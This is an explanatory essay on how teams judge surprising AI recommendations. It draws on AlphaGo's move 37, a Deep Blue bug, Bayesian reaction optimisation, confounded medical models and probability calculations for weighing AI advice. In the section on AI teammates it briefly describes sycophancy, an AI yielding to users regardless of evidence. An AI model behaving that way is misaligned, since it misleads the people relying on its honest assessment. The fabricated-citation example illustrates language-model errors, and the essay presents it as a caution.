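# When an AI Teammate Contradicts the Team: Evaluating and Adopting Counterintuitive Recommendations

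## What counts as a counterintuitive AI recommendation

People now make many decisions with AI systems, from diagnosing patients to distributing a retailer's stock. Sometimes the system recommends an option that nobody in the group would have picked, or one that contradicts something they all believed. The recommendation may be better than the group's own plan or it may be plainly wrong, and the group often cannot tell which. Researchers in management, psychology and computer science study how people respond to such advice and how they should respond. Two moves by game-playing programs, one in Go and one in chess, are simple examples of the difficulty, because later evidence largely settled whether each move was good.

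### Two moves that baffled experts

In March 2016, DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it left a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone in a largely open area on the right, just beneath a lone white one. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee left the room and, after returning, spent nearly fifteen minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, a European champion who had played against AlphaGo for months as an adviser to DeepMind, needed about ten seconds to see how the new stone worked with those already on the board. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, in a game the program went on to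 win.

Nineteen years earlier, on 3 May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was losing the first game of its rematch with the world champion, Garry Kasparov. On its 44th move, it could have prolonged the game with a rook move, but it moved the rook to a different square, where it lost at once. Its operators resigned after Kasparov's reply. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, explained the move in CIO's *Twenty years after Deep Blue*. Deep Blue had a time limit for each move, and if the time ran out in a certain way, a bug could make it play a random move. The team had found the bug a few months before and thought it had fixed it, but had closed only four of the five ways it could occur. A second designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, tells the same story in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, which a member of a computer-chess forum quoted in an argument with the programmer Robert Hyatt (Hyatt,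 in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*). The two designers differ only on when the bug was fixed, which Hsu dates to the night of the first game and Campbell to some time after the second.

Some people mistook the blunder for deep calculation. According to Finley (2012), Campbell told the statistician Nate Silver that Kasparov had read the move as "a sign of superior intelligence". *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) summarises Silver's version, in which Kasparov believed that the machine had seen a checkmate twenty or more moves ahead and was trying to delay it. Kasparov rejects this, writing that he dismissed the move as the inexplicable kind that computers make in lost positions. His aide gave the same denial to Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Campbell later became more cautious and told CIO that any effect on Kasparov was "just speculation". Hyatt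 is probably the better example. He knew how chess programs worked, yet years later he first denied that there had been a bug. By an opponent's account in the same thread, he had argued that the rook move might have been the best the machine could see, which would have implied an extraordinarily deep search. He withdrew the denial after seeing Hsu's pages.

When they were played, both moves came from very strong programs, went against what experts expected, and had no reasons attached. Campbell concedes that Deep Blue had no useful way of describing why it chose a move. Commentators who trusted their own analysis misjudged move 37, though the same approach would have served them well with the rook move. Trusting the program's reputation would have led them to the right conclusion about move 37 but the wrong one about the rook move.

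Rarity is no better as a guide. Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. A random blunder that immediately loses the game would also be rare in a champion's play. Even AlphaGo's makers were unsure about an early move it made in the fifth game. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that the move looked like a mistake and might have been creative.

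Both moves were surprising, so it took other evidence to tell the good one from the bad one. The programmers traced the rook move to a fault in their own code. AlphaGo's win is weak evidence for move 37, since a strong player can win despite a poor move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a newer Go program, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. Like AlphaGo, KataGo learned largely by playing against itself, so its agreement is not fully independent, but it is much stronger evidence than the win.

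### Surprise, challenged assumptions and close calls

Lee and Kasparov were facing an opponent, so neither had to decide whether to adopt the strange move as his own. People who receive a strange recommendation from an AI teammate must decide whether to act on it. They usually have an initial judgment, meaning what they would decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. A recommendation is counterintuitive if they would have judged it unlikely to be right before they received it, whether or not it is in fact right. Whether a recommendation is counterintuitive therefore depends on who receives it and when. Fan Hui's surprise lasted seconds because he had months of experience with the program.

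Suppose a family wants the quickest drive to the airport, and their navigation assistant recommends setting off in the opposite direction to reach a ring road. They would have bet against that route. Yet it can be the fastest without any of their beliefs being false. They knew that the ring road existed and that traffic moves quickly on it, but had not put the two facts together.

An assumption-challenging recommendation can be right only if something the team took for granted is false. Suppose the same family has tickets for a flight at 12:30 a.m. on Friday and plans to leave home on Friday evening. The assistant recommends leaving on Thursday evening. The advice is absurd unless the family has misread the tickets, in which case following it keeps them from missing the flight. The family has one specific belief to check and can do so in a minute.

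Most recommendations that challenge an assumption are also counterintuitive, because people doubt whatever contradicts what they already believe. The exceptions are recommendations whose conflict with the assumption nobody notices, and a team can accept these without discussion.

Both kinds differ from ordinary disagreement over a close call. If the family slightly prefers the coast road and the assistant recommends the inland road, nobody is surprised, and the wrong choice will probably waste a few minutes. People can settle such cases by preference or habit. Following a counterintuitive recommendation means giving up something they were fairly confident about, so wrongly accepting or rejecting one tends to have worse consequences.

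The 1997 match also contains a clear assumption-challenging move, which retellings often confuse with the bug. In the second game, Kasparov was convinced that a certain queen move would win a pawn for Deep Blue and that any computer would play it. Deep Blue made a quiet bishop move instead, and Kasparov later suggested that IBM had cheated. On Hyatt's analysis, the queen move never won a pawn, so the bishop move was mysterious only to someone who believed otherwise. In Deep Blue's log, the queen move ranked first until a deeper search found a problem with it.

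In Go, the premises were older and more widely shared. Move 37 was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, and conventional teaching held that such a move gives the opponent too much territory below it. A year after the Seoul match, Google DeepMind (2017) reported that players of all levels were testing new moves and often "re-evaluating centuries of inherited knowledge".

### The four results of a disagreement

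A disagreement between people and an AI system has four possible outcomes, because the AI can be right or wrong and the people can follow or reject its recommendation.

| | The people follow the AI | The people reject the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and the term describes a pattern over many decisions better than it describes any single one. If the AI is right in sixty of a hundred disagreements, a team that always follows it over-relies forty times, and a team that never follows it under-relies sixty times. To do better than both, a team has to distinguish the cases where the AI is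 right from those where it is wrong. The AI's accuracy under disagreement is how often it is right when it and the human differ, and this can be far from its overall accuracy.

The table simplifies in two ways. It counts rejecting a wrong recommendation as a success, even though the people's own plan may also be wrong. A doctor who rejects the AI's mistaken diagnosis but keeps her own mistaken one has not helped the patient. The table also treats following a recommendation as all or nothing, but people often move only part of the way toward an estimate. If a team expects a job to take ten weeks, the AI estimates twenty, and the team settles on fourteen, it has moved 40% of the way. Psychologists call that share the weight on advice.

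People can also reach an appropriate outcome in the table by luck. In one example from *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo consider a system that suggests a diagnosis the physician wasn't considering. In an engaged response, the physician tries to understand the reasoning behind the suggestion and then decides how to use it. In an unengaged response, she accepts or refuses it blindly. Blindly accepting a correct diagnosis counts as appropriate reliance in the table, but the same habit will produce over-reliance as soon as the system errs. Engagement takes time, though, and organisations often buy these systems to save time.

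Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own checking and search for information. It leads to over-reliance, and a later section covers the experiments on it. Algorithm aversion, which leads to under-reliance, is reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* defines the term more loosely, as any reluctance to accept algorithmic recommendations. In its example, employees who allocate products to stores at the fashion group Tapestry more readily overruled an algorithm they could inspect than one they could not. Under this looser definition, an employee who overrules a program because she has found a real fault in it would count as biased, even though she is relying on it appropriately.

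The same person can underrate a machine because it is a computer and then, within hours, overrate it for the same reason. Kasparov's aide told Foo that Kasparov began the second game of the 1997 match by setting traps that computers had always fallen into. Deep Blue avoided them with a very strong move. It later made an error that allowed a draw, but Kasparov resigned without seeing the draw. By his own account, which Collins reports, he was not looking for chances that he thought a computer would have spotted.

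### Teammates, tools and the systems of 2026

An AI teammate is an AI system that contributes proposals to a decision people also take part in, whereas a tool only carries out instructions. A spreadsheet is a tool even when its total surprises everyone, because it doesn't propose anything. The same program can fill either role. A chess engine is a tool when a player uses it to check her own line for blunders and a teammate when it suggests what to play next. Calling a system a teammate doesn't imply that it has feelings or loyalty.

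In an early case from Go, two professionals, Gu Li and Lian Xiao, each played a game of Pair Go in May 2017 with what Google's *AlphaGo's next move* calls "AlphaGo teammates". Partners in Pair Go take turns without conferring, so each man had to build on the program's last move. Lian said afterwards that he had meant to understand how AlphaGo thought, but had perhaps ended up dragging it towards his own ideas.

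An AI teammate is useful in a disagreement only if its proposals can stay different from the team's. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with the user or give way under pushback regardless of the evidence, makes it useless in this role. When its proposals do stay different, the human and AI together can do better than either does alone, which is called complementarity. Campbell had complementarity in mind when he described a medical assistant that offers alternative diagnoses for a physician to accept or reject.

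He also gave an example of why the physician should sometimes reject them. IBM had built a system that classified photographs of skin lesions, often more accurately than human experts. It might report an 85 per cent chance of cancer and recommend a biopsy. That number helps only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 85 of every 100 such lesions are cancerous. Even then, the physician may know something from the patient's history that gives the lesion a harmless explanation. Private information is relevant facts that the people know and the AI does not, and making the classifier more accurate does not supply them.

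AlphaGo could only play Go, but AI systems can now outdo the people they work with in many more fields. In a March 2026 essay, Hassabis reports that a version of Google's Gemini model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. He also calls the company's scientific models "highly specialized" and says that fundamental breakthroughs will need general systems that can find connections between subjects. A team may therefore work with a system that is better than all of its members at one part of a problem but unreliable on the next, and be unable to tell the difference from its tone.

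When programs were weak, a team could dismiss nearly every proposal that seemed absurd and lose very little. As programs improve, more of these proposals turn out to be sound, so a team that keeps dismissing them misses more good advice. Accepting them all remains dangerous, because even a stronger program can have a bug or lack a fact that everyone on the team knows.

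## Why a capable system proposes what people would not

Deep Blue's rook move came from a bug, but a system working as intended can also surprise people. It may have searched options that people ignore out of habit, found a pattern in more records than anyone could read, or planned further ahead than its users. Such recommendations are often sound. Others come from misleading data, a missing fact, the wrong goal, unfamiliar conditions or fabrication. The two kinds look alike at first, so a team has to ask how the system reached its recommendation.

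### Options that habit excludes

Chemists who want a higher yield from a reaction can change the solvent, the temperature and much else. They cannot try every combination, so they tend to start from what worked in similar reactions. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next experiments. After a few initial experiments, a program fits a statistical model that predicts the yield of every untried combination, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The program picks the experiments with the highest "expected improvement", the chemists run them, and the program updates its model and picks again.

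Expected improvement is the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best yield so far, counting any result that falls short as zero. If the best yield is *y*, and the prediction for an option follows a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

EI = (*m* − *y*)Φ(*z*) + *s*φ(*z*), with *z* = (*m* − *y*)/*s*,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*. Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. A familiar option has a predicted yield of 72%, give or take 1 point, and an odd one has a predicted yield of 65%, give or take 15. The expected improvement is about 2.0 points for the familiar option and 3.8 for the odd one. The program therefore proposes the odd one, although its own best guess is that the yield will be lower. A chemist who reads the proposal as a forecast of success has misunderstood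 it.

*Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with expert chemists. The researchers took a palladium-catalysed reaction that mattered to the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and ran it in the laboratory under all 1,728 combinations of 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and change how it behaves), four bases, four solvents, three temperatures and three concentrations. Fifty people, including company chemists and engineers and academics from four universities, then played an online game in which every "experiment" returned the real result. Each player could run five experiments a round for up to 20 rounds, without consulting books or colleagues. The program also ran five at a time, in 50 separate attempts that each began with five random experiments.

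Every attempt by the program reached the best yield, typically within 50 experiments. Only 28 of the 50 people came within 1% of it. People led by 15 points of yield in the first round, according to the researchers' replies to reviewers, which the journal published as *Bayesian Reaction Optimization as A Tool for Chemical Synthesis* (2021). The program's average overtook theirs within three rounds.

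The program was clearly more reliable than the players, but some of its advantage may have come from running more experiments. Most players stopped before their 20 rounds were up, some of them believing they had found the best conditions. Shields and colleagues therefore calculated how the players would have done if everyone who stopped early had reached 100% in the next round. Under that unrealistically generous assumption, the difference between the players and the program was no longer statistically significant.

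All three of the best conditions used the same less conventional ligand, CgMe-PPh. Shields and colleagues suggest that experts may favor ligands from related reactions, whereas the program started with no information about them. The program also gave no explanation for its choice. One reviewer objected that the study never discussed why this ligand worked, and the researchers answered that the question was outside the study's scope. A chemist who adopted the ligand would have had to rely on the measured yield.

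The same reviewer complained that 1,728 options made an easy test, so the researchers added two reactions with 180,000 and 312,500 possible combinations. In their replies, they reported a 99% yield for a Mitsunobu reaction, against 60% under the company's usual conditions, and 69% for a deoxyfluorination, against 36% under conditions their own laboratory had published. They also wrote that the best Mitsunobu conditions "defy conventional wisdom" about temperature and concentration. These gains are large, but the comparison is with standard recipes, not with the results of chemists given the same number of experiments to improve them.

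In all these tests, the program could search only what people had listed. In *Doyle Lab Creates Open-Source Software To Optimize Reactions*, Shields says that a chemist's biases don't hold the program back within a given search space, but that human intuition enters when someone chooses that space. Minerva, another reaction optimiser, works the same way. *Accelerating chemical reaction optimization with high-throughput automation and machine intelligence* describes how experts pick the plausible conditions and an algorithm then spreads the first experiments across them.

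Such a surprise is therefore usually an option that the team considered possible but would not have picked. It helps to ask whether anyone has evidence against it or whether people have just never tried it.

### Patterns in more data than a person can hold

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, using the records of 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each. A few recent outpatient visits raised a patient's predicted risk, as most people would expect, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it.

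The researchers attribute the fall in risk to the regular care these patients already receive as outpatients. Many are on dialysis and come in every week. Someone who meets such a patient might well assume that a person with so many appointments must be very ill and likely to be back soon. The explanation sounds obvious once given, but few doctors would see enough of these patients to notice that the risk first rises and then falls.

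Simpler statistical methods can miss a risk that changes direction too. Logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, gives every extra visit the same effect, so it cannot represent such a risk unless an analyst adds something to it. Detecting such patterns improved predictions only modestly. On the whole task, the researchers' model had a 78% chance of ranking a random patient who returned above a random one who did not, compared with 75% for logistic regression.

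With thousands of features, some patterns will be accidents of the sample. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 patients from 2013, which guards against patterns that hold in only one batch of records. In a second model, which predicts deaths from pneumonia, the predicted risk jumps at about age 86. Doctors may treat people over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact, so Caruana and colleagues recommend checking it on a fresh sample. A team should first ask whether a pattern reappears in records not used to find it, and then whether someone who knows the cases can explain it.

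### Plans that pay off later

Move 37 looked wrong partly because its benefit came about a hundred moves later. In ordinary work, the first step of a sensible plan can seem wasteful for the same reason.

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, studied this with a computer game about running a kitchen. The player assigns tasks to three virtual workers, who are fast at different tasks, and tries to finish a set of food orders as quickly as possible. Sometimes the best choice is to leave a worker idle while an order waits, which looks like a mistake to anyone who considers only the present moment. In an invented example, a waiter is free now but needs eight minutes to cook a burger, while the chef needs two and will be free in three. If the waiter starts at once, the burger is ready in eight minutes. If the burger is left for the chef,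 it is ready in five, and the waiter is free to serve.

The researchers first trained a neural network to play well by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. They then compared its choices with records of human play to find the single if-then rule that would most improve people's final result if they followed it. They did not choose the rule by how often people and the network differed, because a frequent difference may not matter. In randomised experiments, players given the rule as a tip did substantially better than players given no tip or tips from simpler methods. With experience, they also found improvements that the tip did not mention.

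A plan like this depends on its later steps. In one version of the game, the chef leaves after two rounds, so advice to wait for the chef would be useless. A team that receives a proposal with an obvious immediate drawback should ask which later step is meant to make up for it, and what happens if that step never comes.

### Confounded data

Data are confounded when something the system does not account for is linked to both a feature and the outcome, so that the feature seems to have an effect that actually comes from something else. Caruana and colleagues describe the best-known medical example, a mid-1990s project that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

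The pattern was real. It came about in these steps:

1. Doctors regarded a patient with both asthma and pneumonia as being in great danger.
2. They usually admitted such patients to hospital, and directly to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.
3. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than of pneumonia patients in general.
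4. The records given to the program covered history, examination, laboratory results and X-rays, but did not include the intensive care.
5. The program found asthma together with low mortality and scored asthma as protective.
6. Anyone who acted on that score would have sent the asthma patients home, and so removed the treatment that had kept them alive.

Suppose pneumonia kills 11 of every 100 patients overall, 8 of every 100 asthma patients in intensive care, and 25 of every 100 asthma patients who stay at home. The records contain almost no asthma patients who stayed at home, so the program estimates 8 deaths per 100, which is correct for asthma patients under the usual care. The hospital needs to know how many would die without that care, which is 25.

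The usual accuracy test does not reveal this error. Researchers set aside some of the records and check the model's predictions against them, but the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care, so a model with the dangerous rule can score very well. In the 1990s project, a neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression on one data set, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. Although they could have fixed the asthma problem, they had no way to see what similar errors the network had learned. They used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same false benefit from asthma, which they could correct by changing one number.

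Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 patients from the same project, 1,542 of whom had died. They trained a newer model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model calculates a separate score for each feature and for some pairs of features, adds the scores, and turns the total *t* into a probability, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>). Each score can be drawn as a graph, so an expert can inspect what the model has learned about asthma. It had again learned that asthma lowers the risk. An expert can delete the asthma score or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it is the weaker repair because the model then ignores asthma, which is dangerous.

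The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause but call for more investigation before anyone edits those scores. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana makes the same argument about heart disease and says he believes the old neural network had learned these patterns too. Nobody knew at the time because the readable rules happened not to include them.

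Doctors caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but a confounded pattern that agrees with expectations gives nobody a reason to check it. In both situations, it helps to ask what treatment the cases received. Outside medicine, a team can ask what people did for these cases in the past and whether the recommendation would stop them doing it. The same question applies to the outpatient pattern. It is sound as a prediction of who will return to hospital, but a manager who cancelled dialysis appointments because those patients were "low risk" would repeat the asthma mistake.

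### Missing facts and the wrong goal

Sometimes the system has accurate data but lacks information that the team has, such as a fact about the equipment. When Shields and colleagues listed their reaction conditions, they left out solvents with low boiling points because these did not suit their high-throughput equipment. If they had included such a solvent, a program that received only yields could easily have proposed it, even though any of the chemists could have easily explained the problem.

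Private information can be hard to distinguish from an assumption. The chemists also excluded every ligand that binds the metal at two points, because the accepted account of the reaction requires an open site on the metal. Yet the company's commercial process used such a ligand, which works there only after it has been partially oxidized. The chemists knew this and called the exclusion a simplifying assumption. A program that proposed one of these ligands would have contradicted their list without necessarily being wrong. The team's question is therefore both what it knows that the system was never given and how it knows it.

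A system can also have every relevant fact and optimize for something other than what the team wants. Hospitals in the readmission study faced financial penalties if too many patients returned within 30 days, so the model predicted returns. But as Caruana and colleagues note, some very elderly patients die at home and never return. The measure counts a patient who dies at home after three days the same as one who recovers. If a hospital used the predictions to decide which patients a nurse visits, the system could recommend no visit for someone close to death. The prediction might be accurate, but the hospital wants its patients to be well, and not being readmitted is only a rough sign of that.

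Chemists have a similar problem when they maximise only yield. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, and a reaction that makes plenty of the wrong one is no use. *A multi objective active learning platform and web app for reaction optimization* describes a Bayesian optimiser that optimised both yield and selectivity for one mirror image. On two versions of a reaction, it surpassed earlier human-led efforts within 15 and 24 experiments, out of 1,728 options each. This works when people can state the second goal as a number, which is harder for a patient's wellbeing. A team can still ask which number the system was set to increase or reduce, and whether that number could improve while the thing they care about gets worse.

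### Conditions unlike the training data

A model may be used on cases that differ from those it learned from. After the reaction game, Shields and colleagues tried their models on two ligands outside the original 12. For the first, the best model's predictions were close, accounting for 88% of the variation in yield. For the second, every model did badly, mostly by predicting yields that were too high. Overestimates are more troublesome than underestimates because high predictions become recommendations. (Picking the best-looking of many options also produces overestimates, even in familiar conditions, as the next section explains.) The models were still of some use, since the conditions that worked best were among those they ranked highest.

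Caruana and colleagues found a less obvious gap in the pneumonia records, where no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients, the rate appeared as zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. If another hospital entered a healthy patient's actual rate of 75, the model would still produce a risk score, but it would have no recorded cases near that value to base the score on. This problem would come from a difference in how the hospitals fill in their forms, not from anything unusual about the patient.

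The number on the screen looks the same whether the system was trained on thousands of similar cases or none. A team should therefore ask how many cases like this one were in the training data, and how well the system did in tests on cases from elsewhere.

### Fabrication by language models

Language models write by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. This often produces true statements, because true statements are common in the text they learned from, but it can also produce a false statement that looks true. Suppose a chemist asks a model how to improve a reaction, and it recommends an obscure ligand, citing a paper in a real journal that reports a 95% yield. The authors' names are plausible and the title fits the subject, but the paper does not exist. The model learned what such citations look like, and nothing in how it generates text required this one to match a real paper.

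Unlike the reaction optimiser's odd proposals, which came from measured yields, the number in this example has no experiment to support it. Its precision makes it persuasive, though the model needed no evidence to produce it. Models that can search the web or a database require less trust because a reader can follow the link, but they may still cite a real paper for a claim it does not contain. Asking the model whether it is sure only generates more text by the same process, so the answer is not an independent check.

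The ligand could still work, because an invented citation leaves the recommendation unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. The chemist is left with an untested idea. A citation supports the recommendation only if someone can open the original source and find the claim in it.

### Signs and questions

A recommendation can have more than one of these origins. For example, an optimiser may search options that chemists ignore and also lack a fact about their equipment. So none of the signs below is proof by itself, but each is a reason to ask the question beside it.

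| Source of the surprise | Telltale sign | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| **Usually sound** | | |
| Search beyond habit | The option was on the team's own list, but nobody would have picked it | Do we have evidence against this, or have we just never tried it? |
| Pattern in large data | The pattern is too rare or too complicated for one person to notice | Does it reappear in new records, and can someone who knows the cases explain it? |
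| Longer planning | The first step has an obvious cost and no immediate benefit | Which later step repays the cost, and what if that step never comes? |
| **Usually unsound** | | |
| Confounded data | A group that people consider high-risk appears safe, or the reverse | What treatment did these cases receive, and would we now withdraw it? |
| Missing private information | Someone can state the objection as a single fact | What do we know that the system was never given, and how do we know it? |
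| Different goal | The proposal improves a measured number but seems to miss the purpose | What was the system trying to increase or reduce, and can that improve while our real goal suffers? |
| Conditions unlike the training data | The case, the place or the way of recording is new | How many similar cases did the training data contain, and how did the system do on cases from elsewhere? |
| Fabrication | Precise details come with no source, or with one that nobody can find | Can one of us open the source and find the claim in it? |

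## How far a surprising recommendation should change a team's mind

A team can ask every question in that table and still not know whether the recommendation is right. It then has to judge how likely the recommendation is to be right and whether that is likely enough to act on. The team can use probability theory to answer both questions once it has a few numbers, some of which are hard to get.

### Accuracy under disagreement

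Suppose an AI is right 77% of the time and the people working with it are right 70% of the time. When they disagree, the team needs to know how often the AI is right in disagreements. The team can't use the 77% figure for this, because it also includes all the cases in which they agree, many of them easy.

On a yes-or-no question, the people and the AI disagree only when exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the humans'. If their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the people are, then only the AI is right in *a*(1 − *h*) of all cases, and only the people are right in *h*(1 − *a*). So

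accuracy under disagreement = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

With *a* = 0.77 and *h* = 0.70, only the AI is right in 23.1% of cases and only the people are right in 16.1%. They therefore disagree in 39.2% of cases, and the AI is right in about 59% of those disagreements. If the AI and the people are equally accurate, the figure is 50%, however accurate they are.

Real errors are not independent. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten sets of judgments between two options, more than 41,000 judgments in total, about subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and fake hotel reviews. The AI systems were right in 77% of all cases, but in about 62% of the cases where they disagreed with the person. These disagreements comprised 21% of all cases in which the AI was right and the person wrong, and 13% in which the reverse was true.

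Those figures imply that the people were right about 69% of the time, and that the person and the AI were both wrong in about 10% of cases, compared with the 7% expected if their errors were independent. Some cases evidently mislead both people and AI. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, a second person who judged the case without seeing the AI's answer was right only 47% of the time.

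A slightly different formula allows for shared errors. The share of cases in which only the AI is right, minus the share in which only the people are right, always equals *a* − *h*. The two shares add up to *d*, the rate of disagreement. It follows that

accuracy under disagreement = ½ + (*a* − *h*) / 2*d*.

Shared errors make disagreements rarer without changing the AI's lead, so the same lead counts for more in each disagreement. (They also make agreement less reassuring.)

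How often the AI is right when it disagrees with people varies greatly from task to task. On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, little better than guessing, and they disagreed in 49% of cases. On a set of book reviews to be classified as positive or negative, the AI was right 84% of the time and people 88%, and they disagreed in 22% of cases. By the second formula, the AI was right in about 87% of disagreements over hotels but only about 41% of those over books. So although the two systems were almost equally accurate overall, a team that disagrees with them should usually accept the hotel system's answer and reject the book system's.

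A team can work out for itself how far an AI's answers should change its mind only if it writes down its initial judgments before seeing those answers and later finds out who was right.

### Updating on a recommendation the team doubts

An AI's accuracy when it disagrees with the team is an average over cases where the team was unsure and cases where it was nearly certain. A counterintuitive recommendation contradicts something the team was fairly sure of, so the team should take that confidence into account. It can do so with Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form multiplies the team's old odds that the AI's answer is true by a likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The ratio is how many times more likely the AI is to give this answer if it is true than if it is false.

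Suppose an alarm at a chemical plant reports high pressure in a tank. The engineers have always trusted the sensor and think there is only a 5% chance that it is faulty. An AI system that is right 90% of the time on such yes-or-no questions concludes that it is faulty. The engineers' prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The system gives this answer 90% of the time when a sensor is faulty and 10% of the time when it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives new odds of 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. The engineers should take the possibility of a fault much more seriously than before but still think the sensor is probably working.

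If the engineers' confidence is well calibrated, this is the first disagreement formula with *h* = 0.95. An AI that is right nine times out of ten is therefore wrong in about two-thirds of its disagreements with people who have good reason to be 95% confident.

Now suppose the plant has shut down and any one of ten parts could be the cause. The engineers again put the chance that it is the sensor at 5%, and the system, again right 90% of the time, names the sensor. If another part is to blame, the system has made an error, which happens 10% of the time. If errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong parts, the chance that it names the sensor by mistake is 0.10/9, or about 1.1%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.10/9, which is 81. The prior odds of 1 to 19 become 81 to 19, so the sensor is now 81% likely to be the cause.

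The system is no more accurate than before, but a mistaken system is now unlikely to pick the sensor. With ten options there are nine possible wrong answers, instead of the single one in a yes-or-no question.

A system's errors are seldom spread evenly across the options, however. When it misses the true cause, it will tend to name a part that produces similar symptoms. It would also name the sensor too often if it were trained on records in which technicians blamed the sensor whenever they were unsure. If half of the system's errors wrongly name the sensor, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, and the probability is about 49%. If all of them do, the probability is back to 32%. Before giving extra weight to the fact that the system picked one option out of ten, the engineers should count how often it has wrongly picked that option in the past.

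A single accuracy figure can hide the same problem on a yes-or-no question. Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time in a test on equal numbers of faulty and working sensors. One detects 82% of the faulty sensors and wrongly flags 2% of the working ones. The other detects 98% and wrongly flags 18%. If the first system flags the engineers' sensor, the probability that the sensor is faulty rises from 5% to about 68%. If the second does, the probability rises to only about 22%, because more of its warnings are false alarms.

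The engineers should also check their own 5%. If a fifth of the things they call 5% likely turn out to be true, the old odds should be 1 to 4, and the same 90%-accurate answer raises the probability to 69%. They must also ask what the 5% is based on. Suppose they chose it because a technician replaced the sensor last week. If the system had no access to the maintenance log, the replacement is private information, and the engineers are right to combine it with the AI's answer. If the system had the log and still named the sensor, its answer already takes the replacement into account, and counting it again would make the engineers too sceptical.

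Often, nobody has told the team how the system errs. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed people photographs of faces, followed by an AI's opinion that the person was more likely over or under 21. They point out that when the process that produces such opinions is unknown, no single answer is the correct Bayesian one without further assumptions. A team that assumes 90% accuracy ends at 32% in the sensor example, and one that assumes 70% ends at 11%, and neither has made a mistake in its arithmetic. (How people actually change their minds is the subject of the next section.)

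### When the system's reliability is in doubt

A team that doesn't know how reliable a system is can learn something about its reliability from what it recommends. If a stranger announces that the Earth is flat, most listeners will trust the stranger less and barely change their minds about the Earth's shape. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann turned this intuition into a model. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) explains the model and compares it with experiments. In its simplest form, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one reports at random.

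Suppose the engineers give the system an 80% chance of being reliable. Its expected accuracy is then 90%, because it is always right in the 80% and right half the time in the other 20%. It now calls the sensor faulty, which they thought 5% likely. This could have happened in two ways:

1. The system is reliable and the sensor is faulty, with a probability of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04.
2. The system is unreliable and happened to give this answer, with a probability of 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10.

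The total is 0.14, so the chance that the system is reliable has fallen from 80% to 0.04/0.14, or about 29%. The chance that the sensor is faulty has still risen to 32%, as before. It is a few points above 29% because the system may have flipped a coin and happened to be right. It is therefore rational for the engineers to respond to the same sentence by believing the claim more and trusting the system less. If they had thought the claim 95% likely beforehand, their trust would have risen to about 88%.

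A claim lowers the team's trust in the system when the team thought the claim was less likely to be true than an unreliable system was to make it. On a yes-or-no question, that means any claim the team gave less than a 50% chance. With ten options, a system guessing at random would name the sensor only 10% of the time, so the same surprising answer lowers trust only from 80% to 67%.

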